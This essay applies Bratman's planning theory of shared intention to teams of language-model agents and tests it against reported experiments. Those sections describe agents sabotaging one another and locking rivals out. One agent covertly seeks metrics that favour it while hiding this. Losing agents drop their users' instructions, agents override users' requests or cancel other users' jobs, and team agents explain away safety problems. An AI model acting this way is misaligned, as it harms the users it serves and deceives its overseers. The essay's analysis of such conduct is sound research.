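# Meshing subplans and mutual responsiveness as tests for shared intention among AI agents

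## Bratman's theory of acting together and teams of AI agents

The planning theory of acting together is an account of what distinguishes people who do something together from people who do the same things side by side. Michael Bratman, a philosopher at Stanford University, has developed it over about three decades with small human groups in mind, such as two people painting a house, a string quartet or friends on a trip. Software developers now also run teams of AI agents that split a task, send each other messages and change their plans when a partner's work gets in the way. Such a team might act together in Bratman's sense, or it might only coordinate well. Observing the agents can help decide which, because the theory breaks acting together into separate conditions, and most of them concern what a participant would do if circumstances changed.

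### Walking together and walking alongside

People on a crowded pavement usually avoid colliding by watching one another, guessing where the next person will step and adjusting their own steps. Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, takes this example from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert and grants that it involves complex forms of mutual responsiveness. But these strangers are not walking together in the way two friends might.

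In *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, Bratman (2008) varies the example by imagining two companions walking on Fifth Avenue in New York while another man, the Stranger, happens to keep pace beside them. On one game-theoretic explanation of the companionship, each does what best serves his own ends given what the others are doing, and all of them know it. But this is equally true of the Stranger, who may even be hoping to hold the other two up, so the explanation is missing something. The Stranger expects them to keep walking, since he cannot stop them, and plans his own steps around that, but he does not intend that they keep walking. He need not be ready to help if one of them is in difficulty, and he might take a chance to thwart them.

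Shared intention doesn't have to show in how people move. Old friends on their morning walk and two strangers on the same path can look alike, as Szigeti points out in *Review of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Agency*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* retells a similar case from John Searle, in which picnickers run to a shelter because it has started to rain, and dancers make the same movements as part of a performance. For the same reason, a log of smooth teamwork between AI agents is weak evidence of shared intention. The friends and the strangers would act differently if something went wrong, so the informative experiments on AI agents are mostly those in which something goes wrong.

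### Intentions as parts of plans

Bratman's explanation begins with one person's plan. Suppose a man plans to visit his sister in Boston next month. He now has to work out how to get there, so he looks for an airline ticket. The plan also rules out some options, such as buying a ticket to Paris instead. He can leave other details open for now, such as how he will get from the airport to his sister's house, because he can trust himself to settle them in time. Plans are partial in this way because people have limited capacity to work out details in advance and limited knowledge of the future. The pieces that later fill in the plan, here the flight and the ride from the airport, are its subplans.

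On this view, an intention is an element of such a plan and is subject to norms of rationality. Consistency requires that a person be able to combine their intentions into one larger plan that is possible given their beliefs. Means-end coherence requires that they settle on the necessary means in time, so someone who intends to be in Boston tomorrow but has given no thought to transport violates this norm. Stability requires that they not keep reconsidering an intention when they have learned nothing new.

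Desires and beliefs work differently from intentions. A person can want incompatible things without being irrational, and someone who believes he will offend a guest at a party doesn't have to work out how to do it. The most important difference for teams is that intentions filter out conflicting options. A person who intends an outcome is under pressure to drop an attractive option that would prevent it, whereas someone who merely expects the outcome can take the option and revise the expectation. Similarly, a coding agent that only predicts that its partner will finish the database module can change the interface while the partner is working and update its prediction. An agent that intends that the two of them deliver a working program has a reason to leave the interface alone, or at least to warn the partner.

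### The job of a shared intention and its building blocks

Bratman identifies both individual and shared intentions by what they do. Butterfill's *Bratman on Shared Intentional Action* illustrates the shared case with two people who intend to cook dinner together. Their shared intention coordinates their activities, so that they prepare the ingredients in the right order. It coordinates their planning, so that each brings ingredients and tools that complement the other's. It also frames their bargaining, so that when they disagree about what to cook, they still assume they will cook it together.

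In his prize lecture, published in the *Journal of the American Philosophical Association* in 2022, Bratman proposes five building blocks for an arrangement of ordinary individual intentions that would do that job. His example is again a trip to Boston, this time by two people.

1. Each intends that the two of them travel to Boston together, in a sense of "travel together" that covers even two people who simply take the same plane.
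2. Each intends that they do so partly by way of the other's intention that they do, which excludes throwing the other into the boot of a car.
3. Each intends that they do so by way of subplans that mesh, and by way of a responsiveness of each to the other that keeps the trip on course.
4. Each one's intention will persist, other things equal, if but only if the other's does.
5. These facts are to a large extent out in the open, in that each participant can come to know them from evidence.

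The account uses "travel together" in a thin sense that doesn't assume the travellers share an intention, because otherwise its definition of shared intention would be circular. Philosophers write J for the joint activity described in this neutral way.

Bratman claims that two people with these intentions will normally act together if each is rational in the ordinary individual way. His 2008 paper gives the example of two people who intend to go to New York together, one planning to drive and the other to take the train. Each intends that their subplans fit, so the clash puts each person's own plans at odds with the ordinary norms of consistency and coherence. They will normally adjust, perhaps after some bargaining. This coordination requires neither a group mind nor the special "we-intention" that Searle posits, which differs from the intentions people have when they act alone.

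Gilbert argues, against Bratman, that people who act together are party to a joint commitment, which gives them obligations to one another and cannot be reduced to individual attitudes. Bratman replies that such obligations are common but not essential. His counterexample is two admirers of Ayn Rand who sing together after each has declared that neither owes the other anything. His position is more convenient for studying AI agents, because investigators can adopt it without first settling whether one program can owe another anything.

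The theory is less demanding than the list suggests in two further ways. First, the complicated contents of the intentions may be tacit. A participant may consciously think only "we're going to Boston", so long as he is disposed to track the other's intentions and to be annoyed with himself when he fails to support them. An AI agent therefore can't be ruled out just because it never writes "I intend that our subplans mesh". Second, the participants may have quite different reasons for taking part.

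Bratman's list of conditions has changed over the years. *Shared Cooperative Activity* (Bratman, 1999), first published in 1992, aimed to describe fully cooperative activity, of which shared intention is only one ingredient. Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, lists the defining features of such activity as mutual responsiveness, commitment to the joint activity and commitment to mutual support. Butterfill notes that Bratman then presented his conditions as individually necessary and jointly sufficient, but by 1997 claimed only that they were sufficient. The 1993 list is the shortest and covers only shared intention. Its conditions are that each participant intends that they J, that each intends that they do so because of both intentions and meshing subplans, and that both points are common knowledge.

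Bratman's 2014 book, *Shared Agency*, has the longest version of his account, which Ludwig sets out in *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality*. Each participant must now also believe that the intentions will succeed if they persist, and that the intentions depend on each other to persist. The intentions must in fact depend on each other in this way. Each participant must intend mutual responsiveness, and the intentions must actually lead to the joint action through it. Mesh is no longer a separate condition, because Bratman now derives it from the intended responsiveness. The 2022 lecture again lists mesh alongside responsiveness and does not list the beliefs separately.

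Ludwig doubts that the beliefs, the interdependence and the common knowledge all belong in the account. People in a desperate situation might form the interlocking intentions with little confidence that they will succeed or that the others will persist, and then succeed. He argues that they surely acted together intentionally, so these conditions stabilise a shared intention without being part of what it is. If he is right, a lack of common knowledge of one another's plans would not by itself disqualify a team of AI agents, and the test would depend mainly on whether their intentions interlock and their subplans mesh. Bratman can accept the example and keep his list of conditions, since he never claimed in 2014 that every one was necessary.

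### Language-model agents and their teams

A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which also enables it to write. An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. A program gives the model a task, and the model writes a next step, which may be an instruction to run a test, edit a file or send a message. The program carries out the instruction, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The model's context window is the text it can take in at one time.

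For a team, developers start several such loops. Each agent usually has its own context, so it has no direct access to what its partner has read or worked out. It learns about its partner through messages or through traces in a workspace that both can change, such as a code repository or a game world. Logs can hold every message and file that passed between the agents, though not the computation inside the model. This gives investigators an advantage over researchers who study human pairs, who cannot replay everything that one participant saw of the other.

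Developers build the channel in various ways. Anthropic's documentation for its coding tool Claude Code distinguishes subagents from agent teams. A main agent starts a subagent, which does its work and returns a result to the main agent. Members of an agent team have fully independent contexts, coordinate through a shared task list and write to one another directly. In *Claude Code Swarms*, the engineer Addy Osmani explains that one session becomes the lead, which creates the team and coordinates the work. The task list records which items depend on others, and teammates can claim new work as they finish.

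Agents can also coordinate through a shared store without sending messages. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) tested nine models whose agents could save intermediate results in a common memory and read each other's. Agents that saw another agent's entry in a listing almost always went on to read an entry by another agent, in 213 of 215 test worlds in one implementation and 280 of 286 in the other. The models differed much more in whether they wrote anything down for a partner to find. Instructions also affected whether agents wrote. Without a generic instruction about workflow, three quarters of the gpt-6-astra agents never wrote their own intermediate result after finding the store empty at the start.

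### Why peers are the proper test

Bratman developed his theory for groups in which nobody is in command. The 1992 paper covers only pairs and sets aside institutions with structures of authority. The 2008 paper calls this restricted subject "modest sociality". It includes a duet and two people on a walk, but not an orchestra under a conductor or a school trip with a teacher in charge.

The restriction matters for AI agents because a coordinator could also account for everything the theory is meant to explain. Suppose a lead agent divides a program into parts that cannot conflict and gives one part to each worker. The workers' subplans will fit together perfectly, but because of the lead's individual plan. No worker needs any attitude towards the others' work, or even needs to know that there are others. A peer team has no coordinator, so if its subplans fit, the cause is the agents themselves,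 their common instructions or luck. Teams of the kind Osmani describes fall between the two, since a lead assigns work but teammates also pick it up themselves and talk to each other. Whether fitting subplans are evidence of shared intention in these teams depends on how much of the division came from the lead.

Nearly every peer team gets its task from a person who has authority over it. This seems less damaging than having a coordinator inside the team, because Bratman's restriction concerns relations among the participants. His theory also lets each participant take part for any reason, including that the user asked for it. He even finds it plausible that some people act together when one has coerced the other into it. The person's instructions become a serious rival explanation of the team's coordination only when they already divide the work among the agents.

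Group size also limits Bratman's theory. The legal philosopher Scott Shapiro argues that accounts of shared agency modelled on duets and house-painting cannot explain what he calls massively shared agency, such as the making of Wikipedia. Bratman says that interlocking and interdependence get more complicated in larger groups, but doesn't pursue the point. His theory can be fairly tested on two to five agents working on one repository, but not on a swarm of thousands.

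### Reading "intention" functionally

Whether a language model can intend anything at all is a separate dispute. The assumption here is that an intention is any state that plays the planning role: it settles what the agent will do, raises the question of how to do it, rules out incompatible options and resists reconsideration without good reason. A team of AI agents can therefore share an intention in Bratman's sense only if its individual members have such states.

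This reading fits Bratman's own words. *Evolutionarily Primitive Social Entities* (2026), which applies his theory to chimpanzees hunting in groups in the Taï forest of Ivory Coast, quotes him as saying that to intend is "to be in a plan state", and that one understands such a state by its role in planning agency. The study finds no place where Bratman overtly denies that nonhuman animals can have intentions of the relevant sort. By contrast, the psychologist Michael Tomasello, whom the study discusses, holds that shared intentions require abstract and conceptual capacities.

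The evidence on single agents is suggestive but incomplete. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* states at the outset that there is no established method for attributing goals to such systems, and combines behavioural tests with analysis of the model's internals. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* also examines both internal representations and dispositions to act.

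In the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams checks two candidate states against five marks of intention, several of which he takes from Bratman. One candidate comes from research on how Anthropic's model Claude writes rhyming couplets. Before Claude begins the second line, a representation of a possible last word, "rabbit", is active and shapes the words that lead up to the rhyme. Williams counts this as fairly strong evidence of planning. The evidence of commitment is weaker, because representations of rival endings are active at the same time and also influence the output. The model favours one ending without having ruled out the others, whereas a human planner who has formed an intention has normally settled on one.

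*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) tests for Bratman's notion more directly. The researchers gave the coding model Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct lists of two to four small programming sub-tasks and examined its internal activity shortly before it began the next one. The combined output of 122 attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, encoded the upcoming sub-task. A probe that turns this output into plain language described the sub-task correctly about 60% of the time at the end of the preceding line of code, and over 90% of the time three tokens (word fragments) before the new code began. When the researchers transplanted the encoding into a program in a different language, the model usually carried out the same operation in different code. The encoding therefore comes before the action and does not dictate the exact means,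 much like a partial plan.

The encoding also lasts while the model writes the code, but the model does not carry it forward as a person is supposed to carry an intention. It seems to work out the goal again at short intervals by rereading the task description and comparing it with what it has written so far. When the researchers changed what a wider set of 250 heads read in the task description, the model switched to the substitute sub-task in about 94% of cases. Sen Sharma and colleagues leave open whether this is a goal in the full sense. Accounts that require one continuously maintained state rule it out, but those that let an agent consult a stored plan at every cycle allow it, as does the functional reading. Stability remains a worry, because models of the size they studied do not reliably keep a goal when obstacles appear. The result does not settle how the stronger models that now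 run agent teams behave, but it suggests that the text in an agent's context, including partners' messages, may serve much of the function that memory and resolve serve in a person.

*Acting with AI*, a 2026 paper on legal liability, is more sceptical. It applies Bratman's conditions to people who work with AI agents and concludes that the agents produce a "functional illusion" of shared cooperative activity. The agents adjust to feedback, break a goal into steps and keep track of a long conversation. On the paper's account, the user takes this for a shared plan, while the agent follows a computation that may or may not serve the user's ends. Stated that way, the contrast between plan and computation is too simple, since a computation can contain states that play the planning role. But the list is a useful warning against inferring a shared plan from these behaviours. Breaking a goal into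 steps shows that an agent can do its own means-end reasoning, but shows nothing about how it relates to a partner, and even the Stranger on Fifth Avenue could adjust to feedback.

### Fitting together and aiming to fit

Two agents' subplans mesh when the agents can carry them all out together. This can happen by accident, so Bratman also requires each agent to intend that the subplans mesh. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that if the fit were accidental, and neither agent were disposed to restore it after a clash, the cooperative attitude would be missing.

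Subplans can mesh without a shared intention. Suppose one coding agent writes a function that returns a list of dates and another writes code that expects such a list. Their subplans fit, but each may have consulted the other's work, or both may have followed a convention that any programmer would have followed, and the finished program looks the same either way. Agents can also share an intention before their subplans mesh. The travellers to New York may share an intention to go even while one plans to drive and the other to take the train, because each aims at a fit and will work towards it. A clash in an agent team's plans therefore does not prove that a shared intention is absent, and what the agents do on discovering the clash is stronger evidence.

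Some of Bratman's conditions, namely interlocking, mesh and responsiveness, concern what each participant intends. Others, namely persistence interdependence, openness and the actual responsiveness that the 2014 list adds, concern how the participants stand to each other, whatever they aim at. An experimenter can often establish these relational facts from a log. To find out what an agent aims at, the experimenter has to intervene, for instance by changing one agent's plan halfway through and watching whether the other restores the fit between their plans. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* carefully treats its near-perfect reading rates as establishing only that agents accessed a partner's entries, since access alone does not distinguish an agent that wants the joint result from one that happened to find a useful number.

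## Interlocking intentions

Two people's intentions interlock when each intends that the two of them do J, and each intends that they do it partly by way of the other's intention that they do it. Bratman requires both conditions because someone can sincerely intend a joint result while planning to bring it about without relying on his partner's intention.

### The trunk case

An intention that we go to Boston specifies who "we" are and makes the whole trip something to plan for. If one traveller can't afford the ticket, a companion who intends that they both go has to find a way to get her there. He wouldn't have to if he intended only to go himself and expected her to come along.

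The neutral sense of "travel together" doesn't specify how two people come to travel together. Suppose a man locks a woman in the trunk of his car and drives to Boston. They have travelled there together in the neutral sense, as he intended, but her intentions played no part in his plan. Even if she had meant to go to Boston anyway, the plan would have worked equally well had she wanted to stay at home. In Bratman's version, each traveller has this plan for the other, so both intend the joint trip but they still share no intention. His 2008 paper has a milder variant, in which two people each intend to take the other for a walk by twisting his arm. Each can say "we are going for a walk" in what Bratman calls the mafia sense.

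Predicting that the other's intention will be effective isn't enough for interlocking. Suppose the Stranger on Fifth Avenue would like to push the two companions along but isn't strong enough. He expects their intentions to keep them walking, but he would bypass those intentions if he could, so his own intention doesn't interlock with theirs. His actual walk doesn't reveal this, so a good test is to give an agent a shortcut that bypasses its partner.

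Interlocking intentions also don't rule out deception. A traveller may rely on his companion's intention to go to New York and still trick her into taking the train when she had planned to drive. His intention interlocks with hers, but he fails a separate condition, which is to intend that their subplans mesh.

Suppose two coding agents are building one program. Roughly, an agent that intends only its own module would stop when the module passes its tests. An agent that intends the whole program, but not by way of its partner, might discard the partner's half as soon as it is late and write both halves itself. An agent whose intention interlocks with its partner's would first try to get the partner's half from the partner.

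### Whether anyone can intend what two people do

It seems plausible that people can intend only what they control. A man can intend to vote, but he can only hope that his neighbour does. If so, nobody can intend that we go to Boston, and Bratman's construction fails at its first step.

*Conditional Intentions and Shared Agency* (Rachar 2023) sets out a sharper form of this worry from the philosopher David Velleman. Forming an intention settles a question about what to do. If "What are we going to do?" is one question and my intention settles it, your intention has nothing left to settle. It would also be demeaning to you if I thought my decision was enough.

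Bratman answers with persistence interdependence, meaning that each person's intention will last, other things equal, if and only if the other's does. In the example of the two travellers, she knows that if she keeps intending the trip, he will too, partly because she does, and that if they both intend it, they will normally go. So she can be confident that they will go if she keeps intending it, and this gives her enough control to intend that they go. He can reason in the same way about her, and both can be right. Neither has taken over the other's will, because each keeps intending the trip knowing that the other does too.

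Each intention depends on the other to last but not to begin, because if each could begin only after the other had begun, neither would ever begin. A related puzzle affects Velleman's own solution, which builds shared intentions out of conditional ones such as "I'll go for a walk if you will". Abraham Roth objects that if my intention exists only if yours does, and yours only if mine does, it follows only that I intend to walk if I intend to walk, which leaves open whether I will. Rachar replies by putting the condition inside the intention. Each person already intends to walk-if-the-other-intends-to, and learning of the other's matching intention activates it. Messages between agents often have this form, as when one offers to stop if the other stops.

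The control objection can also be answered too easily for AI agents, because an agent with administrator rights may be able to decide what its partner does by stopping the partner's program or overwriting its files. Bratman accepts that in such lopsided cases one party can intend that the other act, simply because the first controls the second. So an agent's well-founded confidence that the joint result will come about is not by itself evidence of interlocking, since that confidence may rest on either the partner's intention or power over the machine.

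### Where the interdependence comes from

Bratman names three sources of persistence interdependence. The trip may be worth making only if both go, because going alone is no fun. It may be feasible only if both go, for instance because each needs the other's help boarding the plane. Or the travellers may have exchanged promises that oblige each to continue as long as the other does.

The second source, need, is the easiest for developers to give agents. They can divide a program so that neither half runs without the other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 45 agents that did not need one another to continue. They searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws and coordinated on a shared forum, but if one agent missed a flaw, no other agent's work suffered. Agents can also exchange promises in messages. It is harder to see why an agent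 would value a result only if it was joint, unless it was instructed to.

Agents' intentions can also persist together without depending on each other. If a user gives two agents the same order, the order keeps both working, and each can safely predict that the other will carry on. But if one crashes, the other may simply finish the job, as its user would probably want. Two agents that keep working until the end therefore don't demonstrate persistence interdependence. To test for it, an experimenter would have to make one agent drop out while the order stood, and see whether the other still treated the work as a job for both of them.

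Finally, Bratman requires that all of this be out in the open. In his 2008 paper, he describes this as common knowledge: each participant knows about the other's intentions, and this knowledge is itself out in the open, so each is in a position to know that the other knows, and so on. Participants need common knowledge because they normally plan together how to carry out their shared intention, which requires being able to think about that intention. They must have access to these facts, but they don't have to work through the endless series. A log could provide such access if both agents read it and each knows that the other does. A private instruction from one agent's user could not, and a message in a mailbox does so only once the recipient can be expected to open it.

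### A joint result or each its own task

Developers give some agent teams a joint result to achieve. In its work on simulated consultancies and software firms, Anthropic defines an AI organisation partly by its agents' working "together towards a common goal". In other teams, each agent receives only its own task. For example, CooperBench, a benchmark for pairs of coding agents, gives each agent a different feature to build in the same codebase.

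An agent can receive a joint instruction without forming a joint intention. Anthropic told swarms of 10 to 80 agents to create a text-based fantasy game and, in the baseline prompt, to form teams and work with each other. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes into the common code, but the median agent worked almost entirely on files it had written itself. The agents may have intended to make a good game and sensibly divided the work, or each may have intended only to work on its own files. The games' poor quality doesn't settle the question. They didn't run at human speed and their interfaces were inscrutable, but Anthropic attributes this to the models' poor taste, and an agent can intend to make a good game without being able to recognise one. The swarms were also larger than the groups Bratman has in mind.

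Safety failures are more revealing, because the same models handle them better when they work alone. Jones (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams on ten consulting proposals and two software projects (a sepsis triage system and a news recommender). Agents in teams were less likely to check for failures of the whole system, and more likely to ignore problems that arose, explain them away or deflect responsibility. The failure to check is fairly weak evidence against a joint intention, since an agent may reasonably assume that a colleague is checking. Deflecting a known problem is harder to reconcile with a joint intention, because means-end coherence puts an agent that intends a sound system under pressure to get the problem fixed, whoever caused it, but puts no such pressure on an agent that intends only its own component.

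Putting one agent in charge of safety reliably closed the gap that Jones found, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification, but group chats and mutual critique didn't reliably close it. The two successful remedies make the neglected part of the joint result explicit, either as one agent's task or as a written standard for everyone.

Two other experiments began with separate instructions. If their agents ended up with interlocking intentions, the agents themselves must have produced them.

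### Three agents migrate one backend

In an experiment reported in August 2026, Anthropic ran three copies of the same model on separate virtual machines. Each copy had to migrate the same Python backend, the server side of an application, to another programming language. The backend was on a fourth machine that all three could reach. Each copy had a different target language and at first didn't know that the others existed. The researchers watched for four hours and ran 120 episodes per model.

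With every model, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work and protected their own, sometimes shutting rivals out or disguising what they were doing. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four groups. Some episodes ended by force, when one agent took away the others' access. Others ended by passivity, when all but one agent refused to go on, or by truce, when all agreed to a resolution such as standing down. The rest never settled.

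Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or not at all, and each of these models left dozens of conflicts unresolved. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. Anthropic suspects that the difference is partly due to whether a model considers what the other agents are trying to do. In the successful episodes, the agents recognised that their orders conflicted, often apologised in notes left with the code, cleaned up the damage and asked for a human to intervene.

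The 98% figure describes how episodes ended, and some of them involved conflict before that. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by locking the others out, then reversed the lockout, and the agents agreed to a truce. Anthropic says that the more capable models were not necessarily better coordinated and could take forceful action more quickly.

In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to a contest in which they would build versions in the different languages, measure how each performed and let the winner have the codebase. In the example Anthropic describes, the Rust agent won, and the Go and TypeScript agents conceded, giving up their users' original instructions.

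### A truce or only a bargain

Before any truce, the three agents had no J in common. Their instructions fixed the language for the backend migration, so an agent that gave way on the language would not be doing its assigned job. Their disagreement therefore differed from that of the travellers to New York, who share a destination and disagree only about the train. While the agents were unaware of one another, none of them could intend anything by way of another's intention.

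A truce provides a new candidate for J, for instance that all three stop and leave the decision to a human. Some of Bratman's conditions are easy to meet here. Messages bring the agreement into the open, and each agent will presumably hold back only as long as the others do. But enemies who observe a ceasefire can meet these conditions too. Each holds back because the others would otherwise resume fighting, and each would attack if the others became unable to respond. Bratman concedes that people who merely do what is best for themselves, given what the others do, have something close to persistence interdependence. The ceasefire fails a condition that Rachar calls being non-precautionary, which requires that a participant not see the partner's intention as an unfortunate circumstance to plan around.

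The reversed lockouts are the best evidence that some truces were more than ceasefires. An agent that has shut out its rivals has little need of their agreement, so if it were only bargaining, it would have little reason to let them back in. Restoring their access lets them choose again whether to take part. However, the agent may have decided only that shutting out colleagues was wrong, or that its user would disapprove. Some apologies fit this explanation. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had behaved badly itself. An agent can regret its own conduct in this way without intending that it and its peers do something together.

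The agents were also copies of one model, and such copies often make the same choice without consulting each other. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave a new branch of the code the same name. Three copies might likewise decide independently to stand down, then write messages that read like an agreement. The same truce among three different models would be better evidence that each agent's decision took account of the others' intentions.

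The contest is a stronger case than a simple truce. Here J is to settle the choice of language by measurement and abide by the result. No agent can do this without the others, because the choice isn't settled if the losers reject the result. Each agent therefore has to rely on the others' intention to accept it. The losers accepted it when a bargainer would have been most tempted to defect, even though their original instructions favored a different choice. If they did so because they had agreed to, this is an example of Bratman's third source of interdependence.

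In its private reasoning, the Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and it reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". It acted like the traveller who tricks his companion into taking the train. It relied on the others' intention to hold a contest but tried to manipulate how they would hold it, so its conduct counts against intended mesh more than against interlocking. Bratman's theory also lets participants join for different reasons, including the hope of winning.

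The agents in the contest episodes probably had interlocking intentions, but only about the contest. The ordinary truces could reflect either interlocking intentions or bargaining. The agents never came to share the users' original aims, and the contest's losers abandoned theirs under an agreement the agents negotiated themselves.

### Agents that serve different users

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied competition milder than outright conflict over a backend. Each user had an agent, and all the users drew on one limited resource. Compromise was possible, but nobody gave the agents a shared goal. The researchers built 77 scenarios in four environments and tested up to five models in each. They compared peer teams, whose agents could communicate, with a single coordinator that served every user.

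| Environment | What the users share | Measure of success | Peer team (Opus 5 / Sonnet 5) | One agent for everyone (Opus 5 / Sonnet 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API key | An overnight budget for running AI jobs | Value of finished jobs, relative to the best possible | 30% / 12% | 64% / 32% |
| Merge queue | Machines that test code before a release deadline | Value of merged changes, relative to the best possible | 81% / 78% | 92% / 93% |
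| Clinic | A fully booked calendar | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 70.5% / 65.3% | 84.3% / 74.2% |
| Personal assistant | A group order or booking | One user's special request honoured | About half the coordinator's rate | About twice the team's rate |

Teams without a communication channel did far worse in the API key environment, reaching 7% and 2% of the best possible value. The clinic had 17 to 52 agents per team and some other scenarios had 16, so only the smaller teams are close in size to the groups that Bratman's theory covers.

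The researchers' prompts show what each agent had to achieve. In one API key scenario, Nadia tells her agent that 40 of her jobs provide evidence for a product launch. Omar tells his agent it may drop as many of his routine jobs as necessary, and Rosa says her jobs can wait until Friday. Together, the four users' jobs need nearly three times the available budget. Each team agent starts with its own user's message and has to learn from the other agents how much their users' jobs matter. The coordinator receives all four requests at once, followed by "Do your best for everyone."

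The coordinator differs from the team both in being one agent and in having a joint result to aim at, so it is hard to treat the comparison as evidence about teamwork itself. The merge queue helps a little to separate these differences. When Paliskara and colleagues told the Opus 5 agents the release manager's order of priorities, the team performed about as well without a leader as with one, at around 97% of the best possible value. A common standard of success apparently substituted for a leader. But the priorities also gave the agents much of the plan, so it doesn't follow that they came to intend the best release for everyone.

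In the larger API key teams, many agents did nothing. With Sonnet 5, 66% of the agents in teams of four acted at least once, but only 10% of those in teams of sixteen did. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the shares were 82% and 25%. Paliskara and colleagues think it likely that no agent took responsibility for setting priorities across the shared budget. That fits what Jones found about safety checks, although the API key agents had never received a joint task.

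Overrides bear more directly on interlocking. In the personal assistant environment, one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. An override was an edit that went against this request, such as removing an item the user had asked for or adding one the user had declined. At least one override occurred in 72% of team episodes with Opus 5, 74% with Sonnet 5, 65% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 77% with GPT-5.6 Terra. At face value, these rates mean that agents bypassed at least one partner in most episodes.

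Often, however, they may not have known what the partner wanted. In episodes where an order went through, the requester's agent nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order (94 to 99% of the time), but the request was in that agent's context when it ordered in only 47 to 67% of them. The researchers then reran failed episodes with a guard that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With the guard, Opus 5 honoured the request in 73% of reruns, against 46% without it, and Sonnet 5 did so in 62%, against 30%. Much of the failure therefore seems to come from acting before reading. Acting before reading is poor evidence of an intention to go by way of the partner, but it also differs from the driver's attitude in the trunk case. Instructions not to override peers improved the Claude teams' results but did not stop the overrides, so ignorance may not be the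 whole explanation.

Some agents in the API key environment interfered more plainly. Any agent there could cancel or shrink any job, including another user's. Teams running the GPT and Qwen models did this to peers' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode on average. The average for Sonnet 5 was 0.59, and Opus 5 never did it. A language model judged whether the peer had consented, and the researchers did not check its judgements against human ones, but the difference between the models is large. If an agent's intentions interlocked with its partner's, we would expect it never to take over the partner's job, but we would expect the same of an agent that attended only to its own jobs.

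### Whether delegated work needs the partner's intention

One might doubt that interlocking intentions matter when people delegate work. Someone who wants to walk with a friend is disappointed if they have to drag the friend along. But someone who orders a program wants the program, and loses nothing if one agent ignores its partner and writes both halves well. Requiring the agents to work through each other's intentions then seems like etiquette carried over from human friendship.

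The API key results give this doubt some support. Episodes in which agents interfered with peers' jobs without consent usually scored higher than other episodes of the same scenario. But the score adds up the value of all finished jobs, so it can be high even when some users' jobs have disappeared. Paliskara and colleagues regard the interference as undesirable for users. Opus 5, which never interfered, also spread its results more evenly across users than Sonnet 5 and the GPT models did.

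In the group orders, bypassing the partner spoiled the order itself, because a correct order had to meet a special request that the requester's agent had to pass on. Orders met the request 56 to 68% of the time when it was in the context of the agent placing the order, compared with 19 to 36% when it wasn't. But that agent needed only its partner's information, and could have read the message once and done everything else itself. The clinic results also suggest that agents needed information rather than a partner's participation. Agents there could read shared notes about patients, and for every model except GPT-5.6 Terra, teams that could not message each other did at least as well as teams that could.

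The partner's intention matters more when the partner is entitled to a say in the outcome and knowing what it wants can't replace that say. The three migrating agents had equal claims to the backend. Any one of them could have forced its migration through, but two users would then have had a backend in a language they hadn't asked for. Knowing each other's instructions didn't solve that problem. The agents had to agree, or someone with authority over all of them had to decide.

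The doubt is right about some delegated work, especially when one user owns the whole product and either agent could do all of it, because that user has no reason to care whether the agents' intentions interlock. This doesn't make the interlocking condition wrong, since Bratman offers it as part of an account of acting together, and people can do good work without acting together. But agents that bypass each other on such a task may only be working efficiently, so experiments on interlocking should use tasks in which each agent has something the other cannot take over.

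## What it takes for subplans to mesh

Participants' subplans mesh when it is possible for all the subplans to succeed together, according to the definition in Bratman's 2014 book, which Butterfill quotes. Bratman introduced the requirement that subplans mesh in a 1992 paper, using the example of house painting. If two people each intend that they paint a house together, but one plans to paint it red all over and the other blue all over, their subplans don't mesh because they can't both succeed. This is true even if each person is relying on the other's intention to paint.

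### Different plans that fit

The painters' subplans can mesh without matching. If one painter cares only that the paint is red and the other only that it is cheap, a cheap red paint suits both. Matching subplans can also fail to mesh. If both painters plan to spend the morning on the only ladder, their plans match, but they can't both carry them out.

Subplans can also fail to mesh when the agents stay out of each other's way. Suppose one painter plans to paint the whole house red and the other plans to paint it all blue. If the first works on the front in the mornings and the second works on the back in the afternoons, they never collide, but both plans fail.

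The painters also don't have to agree on why the house needs painting. Some philosophers require more agreement. Raimo Tuomela's later theory, for example, requires participants to act on reasons that the whole group shares. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a plausible counterexample, in which legislators from rival parties pass a law together although each acts on considerations the other finds unacceptable. It adds that some motives might still undermine the sharing, such as joining in to control one's partner. Shared reasons also don't guarantee that subplans mesh, since both painters may want to cheer up the street but disagree about whether to paint the house red or blue.

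### Mesh as overlap

Formally, take the set of all ways of doing J, where each way specifies who does what, when, and with what result. An agent's subplan picks out the ways in which the agent carries out that subplan. Call these sets S(A) and S(B) for agents A and B. Their subplans mesh if the sets overlap (S(A) ∩ S(B) ≠ ∅). The two painters' subplans don't mesh, because every way in one painter's set produces a red house and every way in the other's produces a blue one.

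In an invented example, two coding agents are building a web service. Agent A writes the cache, which keeps copies of database results so that the service doesn't have to fetch them again. Agent B writes a reporting page that reads from the cache. The cache discards each copy after a set number of seconds, called the timeout. A wants fresh data and would accept 30 or 60 seconds, so S(A) = {30, 60}. B wants to reduce the load on the database and would accept 60 or 120, so S(B) = {60, 120}. The subplans mesh at 60 seconds, the only timeout both accept.

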